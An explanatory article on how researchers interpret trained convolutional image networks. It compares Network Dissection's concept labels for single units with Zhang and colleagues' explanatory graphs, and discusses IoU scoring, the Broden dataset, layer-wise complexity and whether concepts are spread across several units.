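# Explanatory graphs and concept-labelled hidden units: reading a hierarchy of concepts from a trained convolutional network

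## What is inside a trained image network, and what would a hierarchy of knowledge in it be?

A convolutional neural network processes images using a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts from examples. Such networks sort photographs into hundreds of categories, but nothing in the weights shows what each one is for. In 2017 two groups of researchers proposed ways to explain them. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) matched individual components of a network to concepts that people can name, such as a colour, a texture or an object. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2017) mapped recurring parts of objects and the spatial links between them. Both groups came to use the word "hierarchy" for what such an analysis finds, but they mean different things by it.

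### A small image classifier

*CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) presents a teaching tool built around Tiny VGG, a network small enough to follow by hand. The network takes a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels and returns a score for each of ten everyday classes, such as lifeboat, ladybug, koala and espresso. The correct class gets the highest score for 70.8% of the images held back for testing.

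The basic operation of a convolutional network is convolution, in which a small grid of weights, the kernel, slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. Suppose a 3 × 3 kernel has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Over an evenly grey patch the sum is 0. Over a patch that runs from black (0) on the left to white (1) on the right, the sum is 3, so the kernel detects vertical edges. Engineers used to choose such kernels themselves, as *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) recounts, but in a convolutional network training sets the weights.

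A unit is one such detector. It has a kernel for every channel of its input (red, green and blue in the case of the first layer) and one extra number, the bias. A function called ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. For unit $k$ with kernels $w_{k,c}$ and bias $b_k$, the output at position $(i,j)$ is

$$a_k(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\;b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{u,v}w_{k,c}(u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Big)$$

where $x_c$ is channel $c$ of the input. The grid of all these outputs is the unit's activation map, and a high value in it means that something at that place fits the unit's weights. The vocabulary varies: Bau and colleagues write "unit", Zhang and colleagues write "filter" for the same thing, and Wang and colleagues write "neuron".

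*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) explains that this design is efficient because each output depends only on a small patch of the input and the same weights apply at every position. A first-layer unit in Tiny VGG therefore needs only 27 weights and a bias to cover the whole image. If a ladybug in the image moves to the right, it produces the same pattern of activation further to the right.

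A unit in the second layer takes the first layer's activation maps as its input channels. If one of those maps marks vertical edges and another marks horizontal ones, a second-layer unit with positive weights on both can respond to corners. A pooling layer follows every two convolutional layers. It keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the width and height of the maps.

| Layer | Size of each map | Window of the image behind one value |
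|---|---|---|
| Input | 64 × 64 | 1 × 1 |
| Convolution 1 | 62 × 62 | 3 × 3 |
| Convolution 2 | 60 × 60 | 5 × 5 |
| Pooling 1 | 30 × 30 | 6 × 6 |
| Convolution 3 | 28 × 28 | 10 × 10 |
| Convolution 4 | 26 × 26 | 14 × 14 |
| Pooling 2 | 13 × 13 | 16 × 16 |

Each convolutional layer has ten units, so the last pooling layer outputs 13 × 13 × 10 = 1,690 numbers. The output layer computes ten weighted sums of these numbers, and the softmax function turns the sums into class scores that add up to one.

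The right-hand column of the table gives the receptive field, the region of the image that can affect a given value. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width from the kernel widths $k_l$ and the step sizes (strides) $s_l$ of the layers:

$$r_0=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

For Tiny VGG this comes to 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 16. Each value in the deepest maps therefore depends on at most a sixteenth of the picture, and only the output layer combines evidence from all of it.

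The formula gives an upper limit, and in practice units use much less. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured the difference in two networks built like AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. They took the images that activated a unit most strongly, covered an 11 × 11 pixel patch at about 5,000 positions on each, and recorded how much the activation changed. At the last pooling layer, the theoretical field is 195 pixels wide, while the measured field averaged 72 pixels in one network and 70 in the other. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that influence within the field follows a Gaussian curve. This matters when naming a unit, because the theoretical field would often include a lot of scenery that doesn't affect the unit's output.

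AlexNet's five convolutional layers hold 1,376 units, which produce about 650,000 activation values for a single image.

### What the training labels contain

Tiny VGG's weights start out random. For each training photograph, an error formula compares the network's ten scores with the correct answer, and a procedure called backpropagation works out which way to shift each weight to reduce the error. The correct answer is one word for the whole photograph, such as "koala". The formula has no term for an ear or a nose, or for where the koala is in the picture. Classification needs only this one word per image, which is practical to collect for a million images, whereas outlining every ear by hand would take far more work.

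Both methods analyze a "pretrained" network, meaning one whose training ended before the analysis began. The analyst runs images through it without changing its weights. Bau and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a network first trained on other data, and describe most of their networks as "trained from scratch (i.e., not pretrained)". Zhang and colleagues took VGG-16, which has thirteen convolutional layers and had already been trained on 1.3 million ImageNet images, and trained it further to tell cropped pictures of one animal category from background. Their graphs of VGG-16 therefore describe networks specialized for one kind of animal, and a graph of a thousand-class network might look quite different.

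Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained only on whole-image labels can contain something like detectors of objects or parts. One of their networks learned from 2.4 million photographs labelled with 205 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" and "art gallery", but not with the objects in them. They removed segments from correctly classified images, one at a time, for as long as the classification held. The reduced bedroom images still included the bed in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. They also found units deep in the network that responded most strongly to particular kinds of object.

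Scenes are a favourable case because a bedroom consists mostly of things that have names. Parts of objects are harder. Zhou and colleagues point out that the mouth, eyes and nose are the parts of a face that have functions and names, but the parts useful for recognition might be different. Many ways of dividing a face could serve a classifier equally well, so a trained network may not divide a horse where an anatomist would. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

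### The two methods

Network Dissection, by Bau and colleagues at MIT, starts from a list of concepts and a set of images in which people have marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each colour, texture, material, part and object lies. The method runs these images through a trained network and compares the regions where each unit is most active with the regions marked for each concept. If a unit's regions overlap enough with those marked "lamp", the unit is labelled "lamp".

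Zhang and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced the explanatory graph, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues published a longer version in *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (2018). They observed that a single filter often responds to several parts of an object, such as a horse's head and neck. Their method separates these responses into distinct part patterns, makes each pattern a node, and links it to patterns in the layer above that occur together with it at a steady relative position. The method needs no part labels, so the nodes have no names. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018), a survey, compares the finished graph to a dictionary in which only a few entries are used for any one image.

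### Three senses of hierarchy

The most familiar claim about these networks is that later layers respond to more complicated things than earlier ones. Before these networks existed, studies of the mammalian visual system found cells that respond to simple, edge-like patterns at early stages and cells with more specific preferences, less tied to position, at later ones. That finding inspired Kunihiko Fukushima's model of the visual cortex in 1980, and the convolutional networks of Yann LeCun and colleagues followed in 1989. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites brain recordings showing that successive network layers track successive stages of processing in the cortex.

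For a long time, the evidence from inside the networks was mostly pictures. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) reports that visualisations show oriented bars and edges in early layers, then textures, then objects, but warns that such readings usually rest on the researchers' own inspection. Zhou and colleagues instead showed paid workers the 60 image regions that activated a unit most. The workers described the common theme in their own words and assigned it to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours up to scenes. Simple elements were most common in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the late ones. This analysis covered only the units whose theme fitted more than three quarters of the images, about 60% of each layer. Network Dissection replaces the workers' free descriptions with a fixed measurement, and Bau and colleagues again found that colours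 and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers of AlexNet, while the fifth had more objects and parts. The journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that interpretability offers insight into "hierarchical structure", but the labels support this only in the sense of an ordering by complexity.

That kind of ordering is compatible with almost any wiring. A layer with wheel detectors may sit above a layer with texture detectors even if the wheels are not built from those textures. Composition is the stronger claim that parts make up larger parts, which make up an object. The explanatory graph addresses composition in this sense: Zhang and colleagues treat patterns in low layers as components of patterns in high layers, and their "knowledge hierarchy" consists of the links as much as the nodes. However, a link records only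 that two patterns appear together in a stable arrangement, not whether the network computes one from the other.

"Hierarchy" can also mean a classification in which general categories contain specific ones. The thousand classes in ImageNet's yearly competition are end points in WordNet, a database of English that places birds under vertebrates and vertebrates under organisms. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) examined which of these classes publicly available networks mistake for one another. In more than 98% of the errors, the networks confused one natural object with another or one artefact with another, although their training did not use WordNet's structure. The study also found that early layers separate broad groups of classes quite well, while separating individual classes depends on later layers and takes longer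 to train.

That seems to put the general before the specific, but *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) reports the reverse in units trained without backpropagation. In its examples, the first layer responds to specific objects such as eggnog, the second groups chains, padlocks and hooks, which are more alike in function than in appearance, and the third responds to settings such as water in the background. The two results may well be compatible, since colour and texture could be enough for an early layer to separate most animals from most vehicles without any unit that stands for "animal". Even so, they mean that depth alone is a poor guide to generality. Neither Network Dissection nor the explanatory graph tries to recover a classification of kinds. Bau and colleagues sort their concepts into types such as texture and object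 but do not rank "bird" under "animal", and each graph of Zhang and colleagues covers a single category.

### Describing a network and explaining a prediction

Both methods describe a network as a whole. Zhang and colleagues say they want a "global view" of how it organises visual knowledge, and a unit's label in Network Dissection summarises its behaviour over a large collection of images. But someone who has just seen Tiny VGG label a photograph of a beach hut "lifeboat" wants to know what in that photograph produced the score. Even an accurate description of the network may not answer this. A unit that responds reliably to water, for example, may be inactive for this photograph, or the output layer may give it almost no weight for "lifeboat".

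The familiar answer to the narrower question is a heat map, which colours the regions of the photograph that most influenced the result. One method, which Zhou and colleagues also used to measure receptive fields, is to cover each patch of the beach hut in turn and rerun the network. Each patch is then coloured by how far the "lifeboat" score falls. Alsallakh and colleagues note that the resulting map is usually coarse, and that methods which trace the response backwards through the layers give finer detail. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early example, which keeps one activation, sets all others in its layer to zero, and runs the network's operations in reverse until it reaches pixels. Grad-CAM, a later and widely used method, weights a layer's activation maps by their effect on the chosen class score.

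A heat map shows which part of an image mattered to the network, but not which feature of that part. A bright patch on the roof of the hut could reflect its orange paint or its curved outline. In *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) object that each map applies to a single image and yields no concept that carries over to others. They argue that people prefer short explanations that use general concepts, such as "this is a bird because it has feathers, wings and a beak". They doubt that naming thousands of filters would produce such explanations either, since the list is far too long.

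A heat map can describe what a network's filters respond to or explain a prediction, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues compared maps of where their graph's patterns appear on an animal with maps from Grad-CAM. Their maps covered the whole body evenly, while Grad-CAM's concentrated on the parts that best distinguish the class. They consider the even coverage an advantage, and it is one for surveying what the filters respond to. It is a drawback for explaining a prediction, because it does not show which part affected the score.

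A graph can in principle serve either purpose. *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation* (2021) builds a dictionary of "visual words" for each layer, connects them by probability, and applies the same procedure to a whole class of images or to a single image. The full graph may contain thousands of words, so the method searches it for a small subgraph of the words that best explain the network's decision.

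## How is a hidden unit matched to a concept?

Paid workers named the units of Zhou and colleagues' scene network. For each unit, they also crossed out any of the 60 image regions that didn't fit the name, and the unit's precision was the share that remained. As a check, each set included three images that clearly did not belong, and workers who missed them could not submit an answer. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech reproduce one result from the last pooling layer, where workers named unit 13 "lamps" with a precision of 84%.

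Zhou and colleagues report that 115 of that layer's 256 units did not detect objects, which leaves 141 that did. The Georgia Tech slides give 151, and only 59 for a network of the same design trained on ImageNet's object categories. This difference may arise because a scene classifier can use objects as evidence for its answer, while an object classifier has to identify the object itself, possibly from parts or textures. The ImageNet network had more units for object parts than the scene network did.

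Several units often responded to the same kind of object. In the scene network, fifteen units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each of the six responding most strongly to a particular type of lamp. The ImageNet network had fifteen units for dogs and several more for dogs' bodies and legs.

Zhou and colleagues considered whether an object's frequency or its usefulness for the task better explains why some objects have many units and others none. Across object classes, the number of units correlated at 0.54 with frequency and at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which the object was the most informative clue, so usefulness is the better explanation.

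They also tested some of the names by measuring how well a unit's active region overlapped the object it supposedly detected, using photographs in which people had outlined every object. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU). Network Dissection uses this measure to choose the name itself. It computes a unit's overlap with every concept on a long list and picks the concept with the highest score. This means no one has to look at 60 images for each unit, or more than 80,000 images for AlexNet's convolutional layers alone.

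### The labelled images

The list of concepts and the outlines come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. Broden has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts of six types.

| Type | Source | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Computed from pixel values | 11 | 59,250 |
| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset | 47 | 140 |
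| Material | OpenSurfaces | 32 | 1,703 |
| Part | ADE and Pascal-Part | 234 | 854 |
| Object | ADE and Pascal-Context | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | ADE | 468 | 38 |

The counts in the table add up to more than 1,197, possibly because one word can belong to more than one type.

Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and dropped words for position because the five collections used different vocabularies. A black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part has three labels in Broden: "cat", "leg" and "black". They also excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car", and every concept with fewer than ten images.

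Broden's scene and texture labels cover whole images, while its other labels follow outlines or single pixels. A unit that responds to one corner of every bedroom therefore overlaps only a small part of the area labelled "bedroom". The labels also contain mistakes. *Hide and Seek* (2026) checked a repackaged version of Broden made of image crops and discarded 27 of 170 concepts as wrongly annotated, though some of those errors may come from the repackaging.

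### From activation map to score

Bau and colleagues record each unit's activation map for every Broden image. An activation of 20 may be extreme for one unit and ordinary for another, so each unit $k$ gets its own threshold $T_k$, which only 0.5% of its activations across all positions and images exceed:

$$P(a_k>T_k)=0.005$$

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, each map has 13 × 13 = 169 values. Each unit therefore has about 10.7 million values across Broden, of which about 53,000 exceed the threshold, or less than one per image on average. How strict the threshold is affects the labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports that at a looser threshold, "brown" became the best match for both a unit sensitive to horses and one sensitive to paintings.

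The activation map is much coarser than the labelled image. VGG-16's last maps, for example, have 14 × 14 values for an image 224 pixels wide, so each value stands for a block of 16 × 16 pixels. Bilinear interpolation enlarges the map to the size of the image by giving each pixel a weighted average of the nearest values. The method places each original value at the centre of the unit's receptive field. If $S_k(x)$ is the enlarged map for image $x$, the unit's mask is the set of pixels $p$ at which it reaches the threshold:

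$$M_k(x)=\{\,p : S_k(x)_p \ge T_k\,\}$$

Let $L_c(x)$ be the set of pixels that Broden labels with concept $c$. The score for the pair is then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

where the bars count pixels. The sums include only images that have at least one label of the same type as $c$. Without this rule, a unit for wood would lose marks for responding to a wooden door in a photograph where nobody had labelled materials.

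Suppose a unit's mask covers 10,000 pixels over all these images, the concept "lamp" covers 20,000, and they share 6,000. The union is 10,000 + 20,000 − 6,000 = 24,000 pixels, subtracting the shared pixels so they aren't counted twice. The IoU is 6,000 / 24,000 = 0.25. 60% of the mask lies on lamps, but the mask covers only 30% of the lamp area.

A real unit would rarely score so well. Slides by Bau and colleagues show a lamp unit at 0.12 and a car unit at 0.13. Among the examples on their project page, the highest score is 0.293, for a unit that responds to trains, and the two best "house" units in VGG-16 reach 0.070.

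The formula divides one total by another, so an image with a large lamp counts for more than an image with a small one. *CFM* (2026) still scores visual concepts by their IoU with regions that people have marked, but it computes the ratio for each image and averages the results.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. A unit that passes for several concepts takes the label of the highest-scoring one. The cut-off is low enough for very different units to pass. A mask of 10,000 pixels lying entirely inside a concept of 250,000 pixels scores 0.04, but so does a mask of 10,000 pixels that shares only about 770 of them, fewer than one in twelve, with a concept of the same size. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable, so the cut-off matters less for comparing networks than for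 trusting a single label.

A layer's summary score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the different concepts that at least one unit matches. Counting units instead would mislead, because many units can match the same concept. In a report from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where the method originated, 166 of the 384 units in the fourth layer of one AlexNet already passed the cut-off very early in training, but they matched only 20 concepts, and at least 19 of them had the label "grass".

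### Later ways of matching

Human outlines limit the method to images that people have already labelled. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced them with a segmentation model, a separate network that marks the pixels belonging to each concept. This lets them analyse any image, including those generated by a network. They also raised the share of active positions from 0.5% to 1% and scored each unit against 1,825 concepts. However, the segmentation model reaches a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects, so a unit's score measures agreement with an imperfect reference.

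Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes matched "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. On ImageNet, whose images and classes were not used to train the network, a simple threshold on the unit's peak activation separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that this unit detects airplanes, but Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found low hit rates and high false-alarm rates in other units labelled by Network Dissection as object detectors.

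Units can also be matched to concepts without outlines. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) proposes labels for units in a late layer that has no spatial map, then tests each label on images from a web search. It confirmed labels for 32 of 64 units, requiring each unit to activate on at least 80% of the images showing its concept. One unit labelled "field" responded to 93.75% of field images but also to 74.96% of other images. Those extra responses would lower an IoU score, since activation outside the concept enlarges the union.

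The definition of a unit has also broadened. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) includes any function that maps an input to one number, such as a weighted combination of channels. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) applies similar matching to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as separate features. In that paper, the feature that best matched "sports ball" retrieved four images, all related to tennis. The closest concept on the list can therefore be correct but too broad.

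### Do people accept the labels?

Bau and colleagues compared the automatic labels with the names that workers had given units in a study by Zhou and colleagues. They used an AlexNet trained on Places205, which has 205 scene categories, and kept only the units for which new raters accepted the human description. That left 57 of 96 units in the first layer and 194 of 256 in the fifth. Raters then saw a phrase and 15 images with the active regions highlighted, and judged whether the phrase described most of the regions. They did not know whether a person or the program had written the phrase.

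Raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer, between 54% and 59% in the next three, and 71% in the fifth. They accepted 82% of the human descriptions in the first layer and 91% in the fifth. The automatic labels come fairly close to the human descriptions in the fifth layer, but most of them fail in the first. Bau and colleagues attribute these failures to Broden, whose colours and textures describe only a minority of first-layer units well.

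The breakdown by type in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* shows that the type of concept, as well as depth, affects how often raters accept automatic labels. In the fifth layer, they accepted 75% of automatic labels for object units but only 39% for texture units, although they accepted 96% of the human descriptions of the same texture units. Some disagreements are about description more than substance. The program labelled one fourth-layer unit "chequered" and a person labelled it "windows"; for another, the program chose "crosswalk" and a person chose "horizontal lines". Both labels in each pair could fit the same images, but they would put the unit at different levels of a hierarchy.

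The test appears to have included labels below the 0.04 cut-off, because it covered 194 units in the fifth layer, while reports by MIT CSAIL list only about 100 in that layer that pass. If so, raters must have accepted quite a few labels that the method would discard, and the cut-off probably excludes some meaningful units as well as admitting doubtful ones.

### What changes the number of detectors

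In the last convolutional layer, ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that deeper architectures allow greater interpretability. Depth alone doesn't explain the ranking, because VGG-16 ranks above the 22-layer GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 ranks above DenseNet-161, although both have fewer layers than the networks they beat. The number of units in the layer also matters. ResNet-152 has 2,048 in its last convolutional layer, while AlexNet has 256. VGG has the most unique detectors as a share of all units.

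To test width separately from depth, Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's fifth layer to 768 units and replaced the fully connected layers above it with a simple average of each feature map. Scene classification accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point, and the number of unique detectors clearly rose. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Either this architecture cannot separate more concepts, or more concepts would not help with the task.

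Training data can affect the number of unique detectors more than architecture does. Networks trained on scenes generally had more of them than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, consistent with what Zhou and colleagues had seen. In the ranking by Bau and colleagues, VGG-16 placed below all three versions of GoogLeNet when trained on ImageNet but above them when trained on scenes.

Retraining can change a unit's label. When an AlexNet trained on ImageNet was retrained on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its fifth layer kept their concept. One unit that had matched white dogs came to match waterfalls. Of the 117 units that changed, 96 moved to a concept similar to the old one in shape, texture or colour, and only 13 moved to a similar type of object. Many units may therefore keep detecting the same visual pattern, which gets a different label when the task changes.

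The largest differences came from self-supervised training, which takes its training targets from the data instead of human labels. Examples include restoring the colours of a grey photograph, putting shuffled pieces of a picture in order, and predicting the sound that accompanies a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors, and Bau and colleagues found that none came close to networks trained on ImageNet or scene labels. MIT CSAIL's reports list 48 of 256 fifth-layer units, covering 21 concepts, for a network trained on sound; 37 units and 13 concepts for one trained to infer camera motion; and 99 units and 61 concepts for an AlexNet trained on scenes.

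The training task seems to affect which concepts the units detect. The network that restored colour received only colourless images and had almost no colour detectors. The sound network had some units for cars and for people's heads, both of which make noise. Written captions also seem to provide enough supervision for object detectors to form. When Bau and colleagues trained a small ResNet from scratch to help generate captions, with five captions for each photograph, many object detectors emerged.

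They also varied how one network was trained, using the AlexNet for 205 scene categories as the baseline. Three repetitions that started from different random weights gave similar numbers of detectors. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely on a few of them. Training without it produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, substantially reduced the number of detectors, but the network was slightly more accurate than the baseline (50.5% against 50.0%). Detector count and accuracy therefore have to be measured separately. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to mix concepts across units, which fits their finding that randomly rotating a layer removes most of its unique detectors.

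During training, the number of concepts detected grew more than the number of detector units. According to MIT CSAIL, 88 fifth-layer units detected 29 concepts after about 12,000 training steps. After about 1.2 million steps, 102 units detected 64 concepts, and the count had levelled off by 2.4 million. Object and part detectors began to appear at around 10,000 steps, roughly one pass through the training photographs. Bau and colleagues found no sign that units in the last layer start as texture detectors and then turn into object detectors. Some did change from one object to another. For example, two units first matched "road", but later one matched "car" and the other matched "airplane".

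### Do the layers run from simple to complex?

The human check gives the clearest picture of concept types by layer. These are the units of the scene-trained AlexNet whose human descriptions the raters accepted, as *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* sorts them:

| Type | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
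| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |

Colours and textures fall from 96% of these units in the first layer to 18% in the fifth, while objects rise from 4% to 59%. The largest change is between the second and third layers. The types overlap in every layer, and twelve colour units remain in the fifth.

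VGG-16 shows a similar trend among its late layers. Bau and colleagues found in 2020 that the number of object classes with a matching unit rose from 28 to 51 between the first and third layers of its final group of convolutions. The number of parts with a matching unit peaked at 25 in the first of these layers and was 22 in the third, as expected if parts came before whole objects. That difference is small, though, and most of the "parts" were not components such as wheels or legs. The researchers counted the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object class's bounding box as parts. With 335 object classes, these halves make up 1,340 of the 1,452 parts, so a unit that matches a "part" may only match half of an object's bounding box.

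"Object" is also a loose category. Broden counts sky, grass, road and water as objects, and a patch of plain colour or texture may be enough to match them. In the first layer of the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the program labelled one unit "sky" where a person had written "blue". According to MIT CSAIL, the third layer of the scene network has units labelled "skyscraper" and "bus", but Zhou and colleagues measured receptive fields averaging only 52 pixels across at that depth. A unit with such a small receptive field could respond to a grid of windows and still overlap skyscrapers enough to get the label. Some of the object units in the middle layers therefore probably detect simpler things than their labels suggest, which would make the rise in complexity more gradual than the table implies.

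The researchers chose the scale of complexity. MIT News reported in 2017 that they arranged Broden's concepts from colours through textures, materials, parts and objects to scenes, with each level incorporating concepts from the one below. Network Dissection measures where units of each type occur, so it can show that object units sit later than colour units regardless of the ranking. Interpreting that order as increasing complexity depends on the researchers' judgement about whether a material is simpler than a part, or "sky" more complex than "chequered".

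The ordering depends on the network's training task as well as on depth. Later layers can combine evidence from a larger area, which objects generally require, but their units don't always come to match objects. The self-supervised AlexNets had the same basic design as the scene-trained one, yet textures dominated the last convolutional layer in several of them.

A network that generates images arranges concepts in yet another order. Bau and colleagues examined a generator with 15 convolutional layers that turns a list of random numbers into a picture of a kitchen. The fifth layer had units for the widest variety of objects and parts, with 19 units for objects and 41 for parts. The later layers presumably turn a plan of the room into detailed pixels, so in a generator the complex concepts come before many of the simple ones.

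## Does a concept belong to one unit or to many?

Network Dissection labels units one at a time, which assumes that single units are the right things to label. At any one position in the image, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet outputs 256 numbers, one for each unit, and these are the coordinates of a point in a space with 256 axes. A weighted combination of the units is a direction in that space. It also has an activation map, so the same procedure can score it against "lamp" or "dog". A single unit is the direction that gives that unit a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0.

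In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues argued that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations of units. They looked at the images that most strongly activated each, and the images for a random combination seemed to have as much in common as those for a single unit. If they are right, the choice of a single unit to label "lamp" is arbitrary, because countless combinations of units would have served as well.

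### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested the claim by rotating the axes. Suppose a layer has just two units, with activation $l$ for lamps and $d$ for dogs. Turning the axes by 45 degrees replaces these two numbers with

$$\frac{l+d}{\sqrt2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{d-l}{\sqrt2}$$

The left number is high for both lamps and dogs, while the right one is high for dogs and negative for lamps. Neither axis stands for lamps any more, but the rotation loses no information, since adding the two numbers gives back $d$ and subtracting them gives back $l$, up to a constant factor.

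The researchers also applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Each new axis mixes all 256 units, with weights typically around 1/16. They found 80% fewer unique detectors among the new axes than among the original units. They also tried partial rotations, and the number of detectors fell as the rotation grew.

None of this affects what the network can do. Write the network as $g(f(x))$, where $f$ computes the fifth layer and $g$ does everything after it. If $Q$ is the rotation, its transpose $Q^\top$ reverses it, so a network that applies $Q^\top$ before $g$ gives the original answer for every image:

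$$g(Q^\top Q f(x))=g(f(x))$$

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* adds a test in which the later layers were trained on the rotated representation, without $Q^\top$ to undo the rotation. The network, an AlexNet for 365 scene categories, had an initial accuracy of 50.3%. The researchers froze its convolutional layers, reset the layers above them to random weights and retrained them. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the ordinary representation and 51.7% with the rotated one. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on this network and on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Both networks lost detectors, and the scene network, which started with more, lost more.

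Units are therefore special compared with random mixtures of units. The need for accuracy can't explain why, because the rotated network is just as accurate. A likely cause is ReLU, which acts on each unit separately and so treats the unit axes differently from other directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such axes a "privileged basis" in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They say this encourages features to line up with units but doesn't guarantee that they will.

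An example from Bau and colleagues suggests why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. The images that most activated one rotated axis showed heads very consistently, but over the whole of Broden the axis's overlap with heads was lower than that of the best single unit. Anyone who looked only at the top images could easily have missed the difference.

The experiment doesn't show that a unit is the best direction for its concept, because a random rotation is a poor way to look for a better one. In 256 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so if a direction combining ten units matched "lamp" very well, a random rotation would almost certainly miss it.

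### Combinations learned from labels

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for such directions with the help of Broden's labels. For each concept, they learned one weight $w_k$ for every unit in a layer. A unit casts a vote at a position if its activation exceeds the Network Dissection threshold $T_k$, and the method marks the concept wherever the weighted votes add up to more than zero:

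$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}[a_k>T_k]>0$$

They did this for 682 concepts with outlines. In a separate task covering 1,189 concepts, they used each unit's average activation to decide whether a concept appeared anywhere in the image. To keep the comparison fair, they chose the best single unit and fitted the weights on one part of Broden, then scored both on another part.

In networks trained on ImageNet or scene labels, combinations of units segmented concepts with two to four times the intersection over union (IoU) of the best single unit. In self-supervised networks, the gain was five- to sixfold. Network Dissection had found few object detectors in self-supervised networks, perhaps partly because these networks spread the same concepts over more units.

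The gain was not confined to a few concepts. This table gives the share of concepts for which the learned combination did at least as well as the best single unit in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet:

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Fong and Vedaldi traced most of the exceptions to concepts that had only 10 to 100 example images, too few to fit 256 weights reliably, or to objects that filled less than 1% of the picture. The falling segmentation figures therefore may not mean that single units become sufficient in deeper layers. In classification, 103 of the 133 exceptions in the fifth layer had at most 20 examples.

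They also measured how many units must be combined to represent a concept. When they used only the units with the largest weights, segmentation in the fifth layer was best with about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Most types of concept needed around 50 units for classification, but scenes needed only about 15.

The figure for colours is probably an artefact of the threshold. Broden assigns every pixel one of eleven colours, so an average colour covers about 9% of all pixels, while a unit exceeds its threshold at only 0.5% of positions. Even if all those positions had the right colour, the IoU would be only about 0.055. A combination of units can reach a higher IoU by joining many small masks into a large one. Some of the gain for large objects, such as sky, may have the same cause. If so, the two- to fourfold improvement overstates how widely the network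 spreads these concepts across units.

A single unit can also represent several concepts. In segmentation, about 15% of first-layer units were the best unit for at least 20 concepts, while many others were not the best for any. In the fifth layer, unit 66 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Network Dissection gives each unit only one label, and neither "torso" nor the name of a single animal would fully describe unit 66.

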